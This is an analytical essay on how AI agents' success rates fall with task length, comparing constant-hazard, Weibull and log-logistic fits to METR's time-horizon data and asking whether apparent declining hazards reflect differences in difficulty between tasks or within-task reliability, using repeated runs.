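Each further nine of reliability now takes about one year instead of two. If GPT-6 Astra has a half-life of 40 hours, roughly the working week that Faisal reported, then under the half-life model it is 99% reliable on tasks of up to 35 minutes. If the trend continued, agents would reach 99% on 40-hour tasks about 22 months later. With METR's two doubling times, the lag would be about 18 or 26 months.

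The lags depend at least as much on the shape of the success curve as on the speed of progress. With Opus 4.6's ratio from the earlier table, the 80% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by 12 months instead of 6, or by about 9 months after Barry's correction. The effect on the 99% horizon, which METR does not measure, could be larger. With the corrected slope of about 0.77 for Opus 4.6, METR's formula would put the 99% horizon at 1/390 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/69, and the lag would be 31 months instead of 22.

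## Does a better-fitting curve show the failure rate falling?

A half-life model assumes a constant failure rate, so it cannot show whether the rate rises or falls. A Weibull curve has a second parameter, its shape, which sets the direction. Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data in a blog post, *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, and found a falling rate for every model. The fitted shape, κ, describes success rates across many different tasks and need not equal k, the shape for a single task.

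### Hamilton's fit

A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but it does not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways of correcting errors. This observation is called Peto's paradox. Hamilton wondered whether larger AI models had likewise become better at getting through long tasks, or just made fewer errors at every point.

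He fitted both a logistic curve like METR's and a Weibull curve to each model's results. He estimated the uncertainty by refitting the curves to random resamples of the data, and checked the findings with a Bayesian model that estimates all the AI models' parameters together. When METR released new data, he reran everything with Claude Opus included, and the findings barely changed.

The fitted κ was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for the people in METR's study. Each time task length doubles, the hazard drops by 7% at κ = 0.9, 24% at 0.6 and 35% at 0.37.

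Stronger models had a much lower hazard overall because the scale of the curve had changed, but its shape parameter, κ, did not correlate with model size. In the updated data, GPT-5 and Claude Opus had about the same scale as people but still a higher κ, which Hamilton took as a sign that people correct their errors better.

Hamilton also suggested that people who understand a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fail later. His own κ of 0.37 for people does not support this. If people succeed at half of 1.5-hour tasks, as Ord read from METR's plot, that κ implies that 21% fail within five minutes and 37% of the rest fail before 1.5 hours. The human curve also pools people of differing ability, so the 0.37 estimate has the same weakness as Ord's earlier comparison between people and agents.

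Hamilton warned that there is little data for fitting two correlated parameters, especially for early models that fail almost at once, and that length and difficulty are nearly inseparable in METR's tasks. The fitted failure rate may also fall because easy and hard tasks of the same length are mixed together, even if each task's hazard stays constant.

### Why Ord changed his mind

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord explained that he gave up the constant hazard because the Weibull shape parameter, κ, was significantly below 1 for every model. If the true value were 1, the estimates should have scattered on both sides of it. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the exponential is a Weibull curve with κ = 1 and letting κ vary can only improve the fit.

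That is a good argument against κ = 1, but it is weaker than the number of models suggests. The models attempted mostly the same tasks, so any quirk of the task set pushes all the estimates in the same direction. Hamilton's intervals may also be too narrow. He resampled individual runs and got similar results when he resampled tasks, but METR also resamples whole families of similar tasks.

Errors in the human times are a further problem because they flatten the curve and lower κ. Barry's March 2026 note for METR gives Weibull horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 before and after a correction for these errors. Under a Weibull curve, the 80% horizon is 0.322^(1/κ) times the 50% horizon, so Barry's figures imply a κ of about 0.50 before the correction and about 0.66 after it. The correction is very uncertain, but it moves κ only about a third of the way to 1, the value for a constant hazard, so noisy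 timings probably do not explain the whole departure from a constant hazard.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected Hamilton's fit to give it a low, human-like κ. Instead, its κ was close to that of other agents. Ord suspected noise, since there is little data on any one model. The figures for Opus 4.6 support this explanation, because they show that correcting timing errors alone can shift one model's κ by 0.16.

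### What the shape changes at a fixed 50% horizon

Writing the Weibull curve in terms of the 50% horizon h makes the shapes easy to compare:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

These curves all pass through 50% at t = h, whatever κ is. A lower κ means higher success on tasks longer than h and lower success on shorter ones.

| κ | Success at a quarter of the horizon | Success at four times the horizon | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 8 hours |
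|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 6% | 1/69 | 7 minutes |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9% | about 1/110 | 4 minutes 20 seconds |
| 0.6 | 74% | 20% | about 1/1,160 | 25 seconds |
| 0.37 (people) | 66% | 31% | about 1/93,000 | 0.3 seconds |

The agent in the earlier example has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's work if the hazard is constant, and a 35% chance if κ = 0.6. Ord points out that a low κ helps with very long tasks, where some success is better than none, but hurts on short tasks that have to go right, so neither a high nor a low κ is better in general.

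The choice of κ matters far more at 99% than at 50%. Across Hamilton's range for leading models, 0.6 to 0.9, the 99% horizon varies tenfold. Ord describes the agents as clustering around 0.6, the end of that range with the lowest predicted success rates on short tasks. At κ = 0.6, the 99% horizon must double about 10.2 times to reach the current 50% horizon, compared with 6.1 times under a constant hazard. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that takes about 37 months instead of 22.

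The last row of the table shows the risk of such extrapolation. It implies that a professional who completes half of all eight-hour tasks is 99% reliable only on tasks lasting a third of a second, which is implausible. A Weibull curve with κ below 1 has an infinite hazard at age zero, and the closer the extrapolation gets to zero, the more this property determines the answer.

### Weibull or log-logistic?

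Hamilton compared the Weibull with METR's log-logistic curve using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The Weibull scored better for seven language models and the log-logistic for the other seven. The log-logistic did slightly better in his Bayesian check.

Nor does theory decide between them. Hamilton finds the Weibull a more natural account of how agents fail, and Ord slightly prefers it as more plausible in advance. But Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, describes a simple mechanism that produces METR's formula exactly. He starts from the idea that a longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard subtask. Suppose that a task draws one random number for each of its subtasks and the agent draws a quantity of numbers that depends on its ability. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's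 highest. All the numbers are equally likely to be the highest overall, so

probability of success = (agent's draws) / (agent's draws + task's draws)

If the task's draws are proportional to its length, this is METR's formula with a slope β of 1. In METR's original data, Hilton found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for the language models, and 0.56 for people. He notes that noise in the human completion times would push the slopes a little below 1, which is where most of them are.

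With β = 1, the fitted hazard falls steadily with task length, although nothing in the mechanism lets an agent learn or recover as it works. Hilton thought both accounts were incomplete. His own leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one, and the constant-hazard account leaves out recovery from small errors.

The two curves are hard to tell apart because they nearly coincide at the lengths where there are plenty of tasks. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 and a log-logistic curve with β = 0.73 have the same 50% and 80% horizons. At a tenth of the 50% horizon, both give a success rate of 84%. At a hundredth, the Weibull gives 96% and the log-logistic 97%. They differ widely only on very long tasks. At ten times the 50% horizon, the Weibull gives 6% and the log-logistic 16%. METR can test older agents on tasks that long, since GPT-4's horizon is only about four minutes, but it has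 no tasks long enough to do the same for the strongest agents.

Ord says the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic curve's, but he does not give the parameters behind this ratio. The two curves just described differ by a factor of only 2.2 at 99%. With κ = 0.6, a 20-fold gap would require a log-logistic slope of about 1.13, and the two 80% horizons would then already differ by a factor of about two. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the agent and the details of each fit, so the factor of 20 is better read as one example than as a general rule.

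The curves can even differ on whether the hazard rises or falls. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted METR's formula to both public releases of its data. In the older release, with 170 tasks, β exceeded 1 for 15 of the 32 models, which means their fitted hazard rises before it falls. In the newer release, with 228 tasks, β exceeded 1 for only one of 20 models.

GPT-5 appears in both releases. Its slope of 1.11 in the older one implies a hazard that rises until about 17 minutes of human time and then falls, while its slope of 0.79 in the newer one implies a hazard that falls from the start. A Weibull curve drawn through the older 50% and 80% horizons would have a κ of about 0.91, so its hazard would also fall from the start. Zhao reports no intervals for β, and some of these slopes may be indistinguishable from 1. Still, the finding that the hazard falls from the start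 is partly a result of using the Weibull formula, in which the hazard cannot rise and then fall.

### Predicting tasks the curve has not seen

A curve with enough free parameters can fit any set of results, so a fairer test is to predict results that were not used to fit it. For each agent, Barry left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and scored its predictions for the missing family. He repeated this for every family and about a dozen methods.

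Besides the Weibull and METR's formula, the methods included a curve with much thicker tails, a logistic curve that never exceeds 99.5%, and several flexible curves with no fixed formula, such as splines and running averages. None of them was a constant-hazard curve, so the test does not directly compare the half-life model with the alternatives.

A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the agents had the lowest error on both measures. The Weibull did about as well as most of the other logistic curves. Barry also tried moving each agent's slope closer to the average by varying amounts, and the predictions improved the closer he moved it. He concluded that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each agent outweighs the benefit.

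This supports Hamilton's finding that newer models differ from older ones in scale but hardly in shape. It also suggests that one agent's κ or β is weak evidence, including the low values for Opus 4.6. With a shared slope, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from about 12 hours to a little over 8 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 models and 12 measures of predictive accuracy. The shared slope did better than METR's original method on 11 of the 12 measures. They then replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, also shared by all the agents. This did better than the simple shared slope on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

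Interpreted as a survival curve, their curve has a hazard that falls almost to zero between 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve is flat, and then rises again. A Weibull fitted to the same results gives a hazard that falls smoothly as tasks get longer, because its single κ averages over this pattern. The curves that predict best do not show that smooth fall.

### How uncertain is the 99% horizon?

Barry's horizons for Opus 4.6 depend a lot on the choice of curve. The 99% horizons below come from extending each fitted curve to a 99% success rate. The last column uses his horizons corrected for errors in human times.

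| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic with its own slope | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 19 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | about 1 h 8 min | 8 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Logistic with a shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 36 min | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

The three 50% horizons differ by a factor of less than 1.5, but the uncorrected 99% horizons differ by a factor of 16. A constant hazard with a 12-hour half-life would put the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes, five times the highest figure in the table. If agents succeed at most 99.5% of the time even on trivial tasks, as in one of Barry's curves, they have no 99.9% horizon. He based that ceiling loosely on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once every 100 to 200 attempts.

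Changing the tasks can matter as much as changing the curve. In Zhao's fits, GPT-5's 50% horizon doubles between the two data releases, from 121 to 241 minutes, although the model itself did not change. Its slope also becomes shallower, so the 99% horizon implied by the same formula falls from about two minutes to 44 seconds.

Even the 80% horizon is disputed. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the data with a model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In this model, Opus 4.5 succeeds on 80% of randomly chosen tasks at a length of around 5 minutes, whereas METR's figure is 42 minutes. Barry replied that a similar model he had built gave recent leading agents 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He guessed that much of the difference came from tasks whose human time is only an estimate. Moss treats those estimates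 as exact and so attributes their errors to real differences in difficulty.

More data could narrow these ranges, but it would take a lot. Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of one another, to separate the Weibull and log-logistic predictions for very easy tasks, where failures might occur once in 10,000 attempts. Testing the predictions at a 99% success rate would take fewer, about 2,500 independent tasks. Where the log-logistic curve with β = 0.73 predicts a 1% failure rate, the matching Weibull curve predicts 1.6%, and a sample of that size would detect the difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level.

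Only 66 of METR's tasks come from its set of very short ones, and an agent with a 99% success rate would fail fewer than one of them on average. Running each task many more times would not make up for having so few tasks, because repeated runs show whether an agent can do those particular tasks but give little evidence about others of the same length.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly for this reason and partly because such short tasks are hard to design and time reliably. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons. That would follow if the curve's shape stays fixed while its scale grows, as Hamilton's fits and the success of the shared slope suggest. We can't tell from the pace alone when agents will be 99% reliable on a given task, because the starting horizon could be eight seconds or ten minutes.

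## Can differences between tasks produce the falling rate?

Ord concluded from Hamilton's fitted shapes that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". That conclusion assumes that tasks of the same length are about equally risky. If they are not, the success curve can have the same shape even if the agent's risk never changes during any one task.

### Two kinds of task, each with a constant hazard

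Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour of human time, and the other half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour. Nobody has labelled them, so an evaluator sees only the average success rate at each length:

S(t) = ½e^(−0.1t) + ½e^(−t)

The combined hazard is the average of the two rates, weighted by each kind's share of the successes at that length.

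| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Hard tasks' share of successes | Combined hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 29% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 14% | 0.23 |
| 5 hours | 61% | 0.7% | 31% | 1% | 0.11 |

At five hours, the agent almost never succeeds on hard tasks, so the combined hazard is close to the easy tasks' 0.1. It has fallen by four-fifths, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

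The 50% horizon of this curve is 1 hour 48 minutes and the 80% horizon is 26 minutes. A Weibull curve through those two points has a κ of about 0.81, within the range of 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for the leading models.

The fall does not depend on these particular numbers. In any mixture of constant hazards, the combined hazard is the average of the rates λ with weights proportional to e^(−λt). Differentiating that average gives

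h′(t) = −(variance of λ among the successes at length t)

A variance cannot be negative, so the combined hazard never rises. It stops falling only when all the successes come from tasks with the same hazard. In the example, the variance at length zero is 0.45², or about 0.2, so the hazard initially falls by about 0.2 per hour for each extra hour of length.

### Aircraft, former prisoners and lemons

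*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 1963, reprinted in 2000) describes this effect in the times between successive failures of air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet aircraft. The pooled times seemed to show a falling failure rate. But each aeroplane's times followed an exponential distribution, so each had a constant rate, and the rates differed between aeroplanes. Proschan explained the pooled result with a theorem that if no hazard in a mixture ever rises, the combined hazard never rises.

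*Statistical Estimation Procedures for the "Burn-in" Process* (Barlow, Proschan and Scheuer, 1966) explains infant mortality in a similar way, suggesting that a small percentage of defective items, mixed in with standard ones, may fail soon after they enter service. It also cites data on integrated circuits whose failures roughly followed a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.5, which means that the failure rate fell over time. If defective items caused that fall, individual circuits need not have become sturdier with use.

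Mixing individuals with different risks can also hide a rise in hazard. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, studied populations whose members differ in how long they are predisposed to live. In a frailty model, each person's hazard is a common hazard multiplied by a personal factor Z, called frailty. Someone with a frailty of 2 has twice the risk of someone with a frailty of 1 at every age. Because the frail tend to die first, the survivors are increasingly robust, and the population's death rate rises more slowly than any individual's. Vaupel and colleagues concluded that standard life tables underestimate how fast individuals age.

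*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives several examples with two groups. Released prisoners become less likely to reoffend as time passes, but each person's risk may be constant if some are reformed and others are incorrigible. If 80% of a population has a hazard of 0.06 and the rest have a hazard of 0.01, the combined hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 after 75 units of time.

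In another of their examples, half the devices are "lemons" with a high constant hazard, and the hazard of the other half rises steadily. The combined hazard falls as the lemons fail, then rises, giving a bathtub curve. Someone who stopped watching early would see only the fall, even though no device's risk ever fell. METR's tests stop at 30 hours, so they could also miss a later rise.

Mixing groups with different hazards can even produce an overall hazard that rises and then falls. In Vaupel and Yashin's example, 95% of the population has a steadily rising hazard and the other 5% is immune. METR's formula also gives a hazard that rises and then falls when its slope β is greater than 1, but this could happen even if the hazard never changes direction within any one task.

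### What a success curve shows about a single task

Ord raised this problem for AI agents in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He wrote that some tasks may be easier than others per unit of time, and that averaging their exponential curves would make the overall hazard appear to decline. He considered this important because the hazard could be constant on every task without appearing constant in the aggregate. He does not return to the point in his February 2026 post.

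Zhao worked out what follows from it, using a frailty model in which an agent's chance of succeeding at a task of length t is

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

Here s is a scale and k is the within-task shape, which is the same for all tasks. The frailty Z varies from task to task and can have any distribution, as long as that distribution is the same at every length. The success curve at a given length is the average of p over all tasks of that length.

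In this model, any curve of METR's type with β at most 1 can come entirely from constant hazards. The case of β = 1 is easy to check. Let each task have a constant hazard λ, and let these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, where h is the 50% horizon. The average success rate is then

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · h e^(−λh) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

which is METR's formula. The differences between tasks need not be extreme. With a 50% horizon of two hours, a quarter of the tasks would have a half-life of less than one hour and a quarter would have one of more than 4 hours 49 minutes. A Weibull curve with κ at most 1 can likewise come from constant hazards alone.

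We can check whether β is at most 1 from the published horizons, because by METR's formula this is true exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In the earlier table of horizons, the ratios for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are all below a quarter, so their curves are compatible with a constant hazard on every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is just above a quarter, too close to tell whether its β is at most 1.

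Zhao's second result covers hazards that rise or fall within a task. The frailty model can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if k ≥ β, and a Weibull curve with shape κ if and only if k ≥ κ. Averaging over unequal tasks can flatten a curve but not steepen it, so the fitted shape is a lower limit on the within-task shape.

The Weibull case shows why. Write u for (t/s)^k. To turn tasks of shape k into a curve of shape κ, the frailty has to satisfy

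average of e^(−Zu) = e^(−u^(κ/k))

When κ/k is at most 1, a family of distributions called the positive stable laws does this. When κ/k is greater than 1, the right-hand side has zero slope at u = 0. The slope of the left-hand side there is minus the average frailty, so the average frailty would have to be zero, and no task could fail.

A fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a k of 0.6, where all tasks of a given length are equally risky and the hazard falls. It is also compatible with a k of 1, where the hazard is constant, or a k of 2, where the hazard doubles each time the agent's position in the task doubles. More tasks would measure κ more precisely, but they could not rule out the higher values of k. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and unequal frailties, fitted a Weibull curve to the results, and got a κ of 0.532, which looks like a steeply falling hazard.

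A slope above 1 would be more informative, because in this model only a rising hazard can produce it. Using METR's older data release, Zhao estimated slopes above 1 for both o3 (about 1.07) and GPT-5. At face value, these estimates contradict the claim that hazards decline, but they are weak evidence of a rise because both fall below 1 in the newer release.

Even a perfect exponential curve would not have shown that the hazard is constant within tasks. Such a curve has a κ of 1, so k would have to be 1 if all tasks were equally risky, and greater than 1 if they differed at all, which would mean that the hazard rises within each task. Ord's original half-life model therefore depends on tasks being equally risky just as much as his later claim does.

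Over the task lengths that METR tests, a mixture of constant hazards with a finite average can come close to METR's formula, as the example with two kinds of task shows. One objection to Zhao's construction is that matching the formula exactly, with β below 1, requires an infinite average hazard across tasks, which sounds implausible. This requirement comes from the formula, whose own hazard is infinite at length zero, where there are no tasks.

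### How much do tasks of the same length differ?

These results matter in practice only if real tasks differ enough in difficulty. Moss's reanalysis of METR's data, described earlier, estimates this variation directly. In Moss's model, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a human, plus a random amount specific to that task. One standard deviation of that random amount has the same effect as making the task 4.7 times longer, so a one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than the average one-hour task is about as hard for an AI as an average task of 4 hours 42 minutes. Two standard deviations have the same effect as making the task more than 20 times longer.

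With a constant hazard, a task with 4.7 times the hazard is exactly as risky as one that is 4.7 times longer, so we can estimate how much Moss's spread would flatten a success curve. The table assumes that hazards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same spread at every task length. The last column gives the κ of a Weibull curve through the resulting 50% and 80% horizons.

| Hazard within each task | One standard deviation of difficulty | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Apparent κ |
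|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | No differences | 0.32 | 1 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 3-fold change in length | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 4.7-fold change in length | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 4.7-fold change in length | 0.22 | 0.76 |

If tasks differ as much as Moss's spread implies and the hazard is constant within each task, the apparent κ is 0.66, close to the 0.6 around which Ord says the agents cluster. If the hazard instead rises within every task, the apparent κ is still only 0.76. The calculation is rough, because Moss fitted a logistic curve to each task instead of a survival curve. But it suggests that the differences between tasks are large enough to explain most of the apparent fall, and possibly to hide a rise.

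If Barry's objection to Moss about errors in the human times is right, the true spread is smaller than 4.7-fold, but a 3-fold spread would still lower the apparent κ to 0.79. The objection also matters less here than it does for the 80% horizon, because errors in the times and real differences in difficulty both flatten the curve without any change in the hazard during a run. For example, if METR records a task as twice as long as it really is, the task looks half as risky per hour, just as an easy task would.

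Repeated runs also suggest that tasks of the same length differ a lot. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of runs, each made by one AI on one task. If the outcome depended only on the AI and how long the task takes a human, and the runs were otherwise independent, about 60% of the sets should have been all successes or all failures. That figure is high because many sets pair a strong AI with a short task or a weak AI with a long one. The actual figure was 83%, so GPT-5 is not the only AI whose results depend heavily on the particular task.

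Nguyen and Fithian's fullest model allows for three sources of differences in difficulty between tasks. A whole family of tasks can be unusually hard, a single task can be harder than the rest of its family, and a task can suit one AI better than another of similar ability. Each can flatten an agent's success curve. Something else, such as a technical fault that affects several runs launched together, could also cause some of the agreement between runs, so the gap between 60% and 83% may not be due to differences in difficulty alone. Despite this variation, Nguyen and Fithian judge the time a task takes a human to be a strong predictor of its difficulty over the whole range.

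Differences between tasks of different lengths can also distort the curve. On the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, 30-minute tasks have about one-fifteenth the risk per minute of 2-minute tasks. Part of the fall in the fitted hazard would then come from which tasks METR happened to have at each length, even if all tasks of the same length were identical.

This also breaks the assumption in Zhao's frailty model that the distribution of frailty is the same at every task length. If longer tasks are easier per minute, the curve becomes flatter and the lower limit on k still holds. If they are harder per minute, the curve becomes steeper and k could be below the fitted shape. Both may happen in the same data, because the difficulty curve is flat up to 30 minutes and climbs again afterwards. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks beyond the current range could bring new flat or steep stretches,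 so adding longer tasks might not solve the problem.

### What survives of the claim

The falling rate still describes fairly well how success varies across METR's tasks. For a new task from a similar mix, the falling rate should therefore give a better forecast than a constant one, whatever causes the fall.

Risk also falls, in a sense, for an operator who doesn't know how hard a task is. In the example with two kinds of task, an agent starting a new task has a 64% chance of getting through the first hour's worth of work. Once it has got through five hours' worth without a fatal mistake, its chance of getting through the next hour's worth is 90%. The chance is higher because the agent's progress is evidence that the task is one of the easy ones, not because the agent has become more reliable. This reasoning needs the prefix assumption and works only if the operator can tell that nothing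 has gone wrong so far.

The data do not support the stronger claim that agents become more reliable as they work through a task, either by learning about it or by getting better at correcting their mistakes. Vaupel and Yashin warned that a pattern in a population can lead to bad policy when the result of an intervention depends on how individuals respond. If agents did become more reliable with progress, it might help to give the next task to an agent that has just finished a long one. But if the hazard falls only because some tasks are harder than others, this would not help. In the example, the hazard returns to 0.55 per hour at the start of the next task, because that task is as likely to be hard as easy.

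The comparison between agents and people weakens for the same reason. Hamilton's κ of 0.37 for people is at best a lower limit on their within-task shape, and the higher values for leading models are lower limits too. The true shapes could be equal, or the shape for people could be higher.

Proschan could separate the two explanations because each aeroplane's air conditioning had failed many times, so he could study one aeroplane at a time. The closest equivalent for agents is to run the same task repeatedly, which keeps the difficulty constant. Zhao uses such runs to estimate k.

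## What do repeated runs of the same task reveal?

Zhao estimates the within-task shape k using the double-success rate (pass^2), the probability that two runs of the same task both succeed. METR's repeated runs supply many such pairs.

### Why two runs are like one longer run

In the frailty model, an agent succeeds at a task of length t with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is the frailty of that task. If the runs are independent, the probability that two of them both succeed is the square of this:

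p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The second step works because 2^(1/k) raised to the power k is 2. The right-hand side is the probability of succeeding once at a task with the same frailty and a length of 2^(1/k) × t. If frailty has the same distribution at every length, averaging over all tasks gives

double-success rate at length t = single-run success rate at length 2^(1/k) × t

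Two runs carry twice the cumulative hazard of one. A single task would have to be 2^(1/k) times as long to carry the same risk. That factor is 2 if the hazard is constant and more than 2 if it falls. If the hazard rises, the factor is less than 2, because the added stretch is riskier than the stretch before it.

The earlier example with two kinds of task, each with a constant hazard, confirms this. On one-hour tasks, two runs both succeed 82% of the time if the task is easy and 14% if it is hard. The average is 48%, which is also the single-run success rate on two-hour tasks. Squaring the average one-hour success rate of 64% gives only 40%.

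If the success curve follows METR's formula, the double-success rate at the 50% horizon is 1/(1 + 2^(β/k)). This table uses β = 0.8.

| Within-task shape k | Hazard within a task | Length factor 2^(1/k) | Both runs succeed at the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 2.38 | 33% |
| 1 | constant | 2 | 36% |
| 2 | rises | 1.41 | 43% |
| Infinite | zero, then certain failure | 1 | 50% |

All four rows have the same single-run success curve. The faster the hazard rises within each task, the more the tasks have to differ in difficulty to produce that curve, and the more often two runs of the same task agree. The differences are small, though, with only seven percentage points separating a constant hazard from one that doubles each time the agent's position in the task doubles.

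Inferring the direction of the hazard does not require the Weibull formula. If the average hazard, counted from the start of a task, never rises, then doubling a task's length at most doubles its cumulative hazard. A single task must then be at least twice as long for its success rate to fall to the chance that two runs of the original both succeed. A length factor below 2 therefore shows that the average hazard rises somewhere, but not that the hazard rises everywhere. With a bathtub-shaped hazard, the factor would be above 2 on short tasks, where the average hazard is still falling, and below 2 on long ones, so a single estimate for all lengths would blend the two.

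In principle, three runs could reveal such a bathtub, because Zhao shows that the success rates for one, two and three runs together determine the whole shape of the within-task hazard. METR's data are far too noisy for this. Even when Zhao only replaced METR's formula with a curve of no fixed shape, every interval included a constant hazard and was too wide to be informative.

Economists use a similar method to tell, for example, whether a person's chance of leaving unemployment changes over time or whether the people who find work quickly were always more employable. Honoré (1993) showed that observing several spells per person can separate these two explanations. Unemployment records give the length of each spell, whereas METR's records give only whether the agent succeeded by the end of the task, so a pair of runs carries less information than a pair of spells.

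### Measuring the distance between two curves

For each model, Zhao fits METR's formula to the share of runs that succeeded on each task, then calculates the share of pairs in which both runs succeeded. If six of eight runs succeed, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 pairs, or 54%. Zhao fits a second curve with the same slope to the pair shares and measures how far it lies to the left of the first. This distance, measured in doublings of task length, is the estimate of 1/k. A distance of 1 means a constant hazard, less than 1 means a rising hazard, and more than 1 means a falling hazard.

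METR's older public data release has 41,629 runs and the newer one has 24,008. The two releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so they are not independent tests. Zhao counts a model as frontier if its 50% horizon is at least 100 minutes, which gives five frontier models in the older release and ten in the newer. Four models are in both groups.

Runs launched together may have the same outcome because they share a technical fault or because the model produces almost the same text each time. This would raise the double-success rate, bring the curves closer together and make the hazard seem to rise. Zhao repeats the analysis using only pairs of runs from batches at least an hour apart. Only the longer tasks have the time stamps this requires, and only five of the ten frontier models in the newer release have enough tasks with runs in more than one batch.

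### What METR's runs show

None of Zhao's intervals for 1/k lies wholly above 1, where the hazard would fall during a task. This holds for 626 combinations of model and method that use all pairs of runs, and for 43 that use only pairs from different batches or days. METR's repeated runs therefore do not support the claim that the hazard falls within a task, but they do not rule it out for every model. The interval for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus in the newer release extends to 1.19, which corresponds to a k of 0.84.

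Many of the frontier models' intervals lie wholly below 1, which points to a rising hazard. These estimates use pairs from different batches:

| Model | Release | Estimate of 1/k | 95% interval | Corresponding k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | older | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | newer | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.82 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | newer | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.97 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | newer | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.05 | 1.8 |

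For GPT-5 in the newer release, the fitted curves imply that two runs of the same task at the 50% horizon both succeed about 44% of the time, compared with 37% under a constant hazard.

How many frontier models have intervals wholly below 1 depends on which runs and tasks Zhao includes:

| Runs and tasks used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
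| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, every task weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| All pairs, tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| All pairs, only tasks timed on experts | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All pairs, only tasks with estimated times | not available | 0 of 6 |

The best evidence for a rising hazard comes from the five models in the older release. The slope of the success curve already suggested a rising hazard for o3 and GPT-5, so the repeated runs add the most new evidence for o4-mini, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5.

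Borderline intervals deserve little weight. In simulations based on two of the models, Zhao's 95% intervals contained the true value 88–95% of the time, so some are slightly too narrow. Zhao also doesn't adjust for calculating so many intervals. The upper end for GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.97, is close enough to 1 for either problem to matter.

Zhao checked the frailty model by estimating 1/k a second time from triples of runs. If the frailty model were right, the two estimates would differ significantly for only about one in 20 AI models, by chance, at the usual 5% level. They differed significantly for 5 of the 20 AI models in the newer release and 3 of the 31 in the older one. Only one of these eight was a frontier model, so the frailty model appears to describe the strongest agents better than the weaker ones.

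### What could distort the estimate?

The estimate of 1/k relies on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. Zhao calculated how far some violations would move it:

| Assumption | What happens if it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the same task are independent | Extra agreement makes 1/k too low | A correlation of 0.1 turns 0.5 into 0.37 |
| The choice of tasks to rerun does not depend on difficulty in a way that varies with length | 1/k can move either way | 1 becomes 1.14 if METR favours tasks the agent tends to fail, or 1.73 if it favours those the agent tends to pass |
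| The mix of tasks is the same at every length | 1/k can move either way | 0.5 becomes 0.70 or 0.32 |
| The human times are exact | Random timing errors make 1/k too high | 1/k rises by 6–11% |

To check whether runs were independent, Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches on the same tasks. For frontier models in the newer release, same-batch pairs agreed slightly less often, with an estimated extra correlation of −0.11 (interval −0.35 to 0.07). An extra correlation of at least 0.26 would be needed to raise any of these models' estimates to 1, so shared faults within a batch probably do not explain the result.

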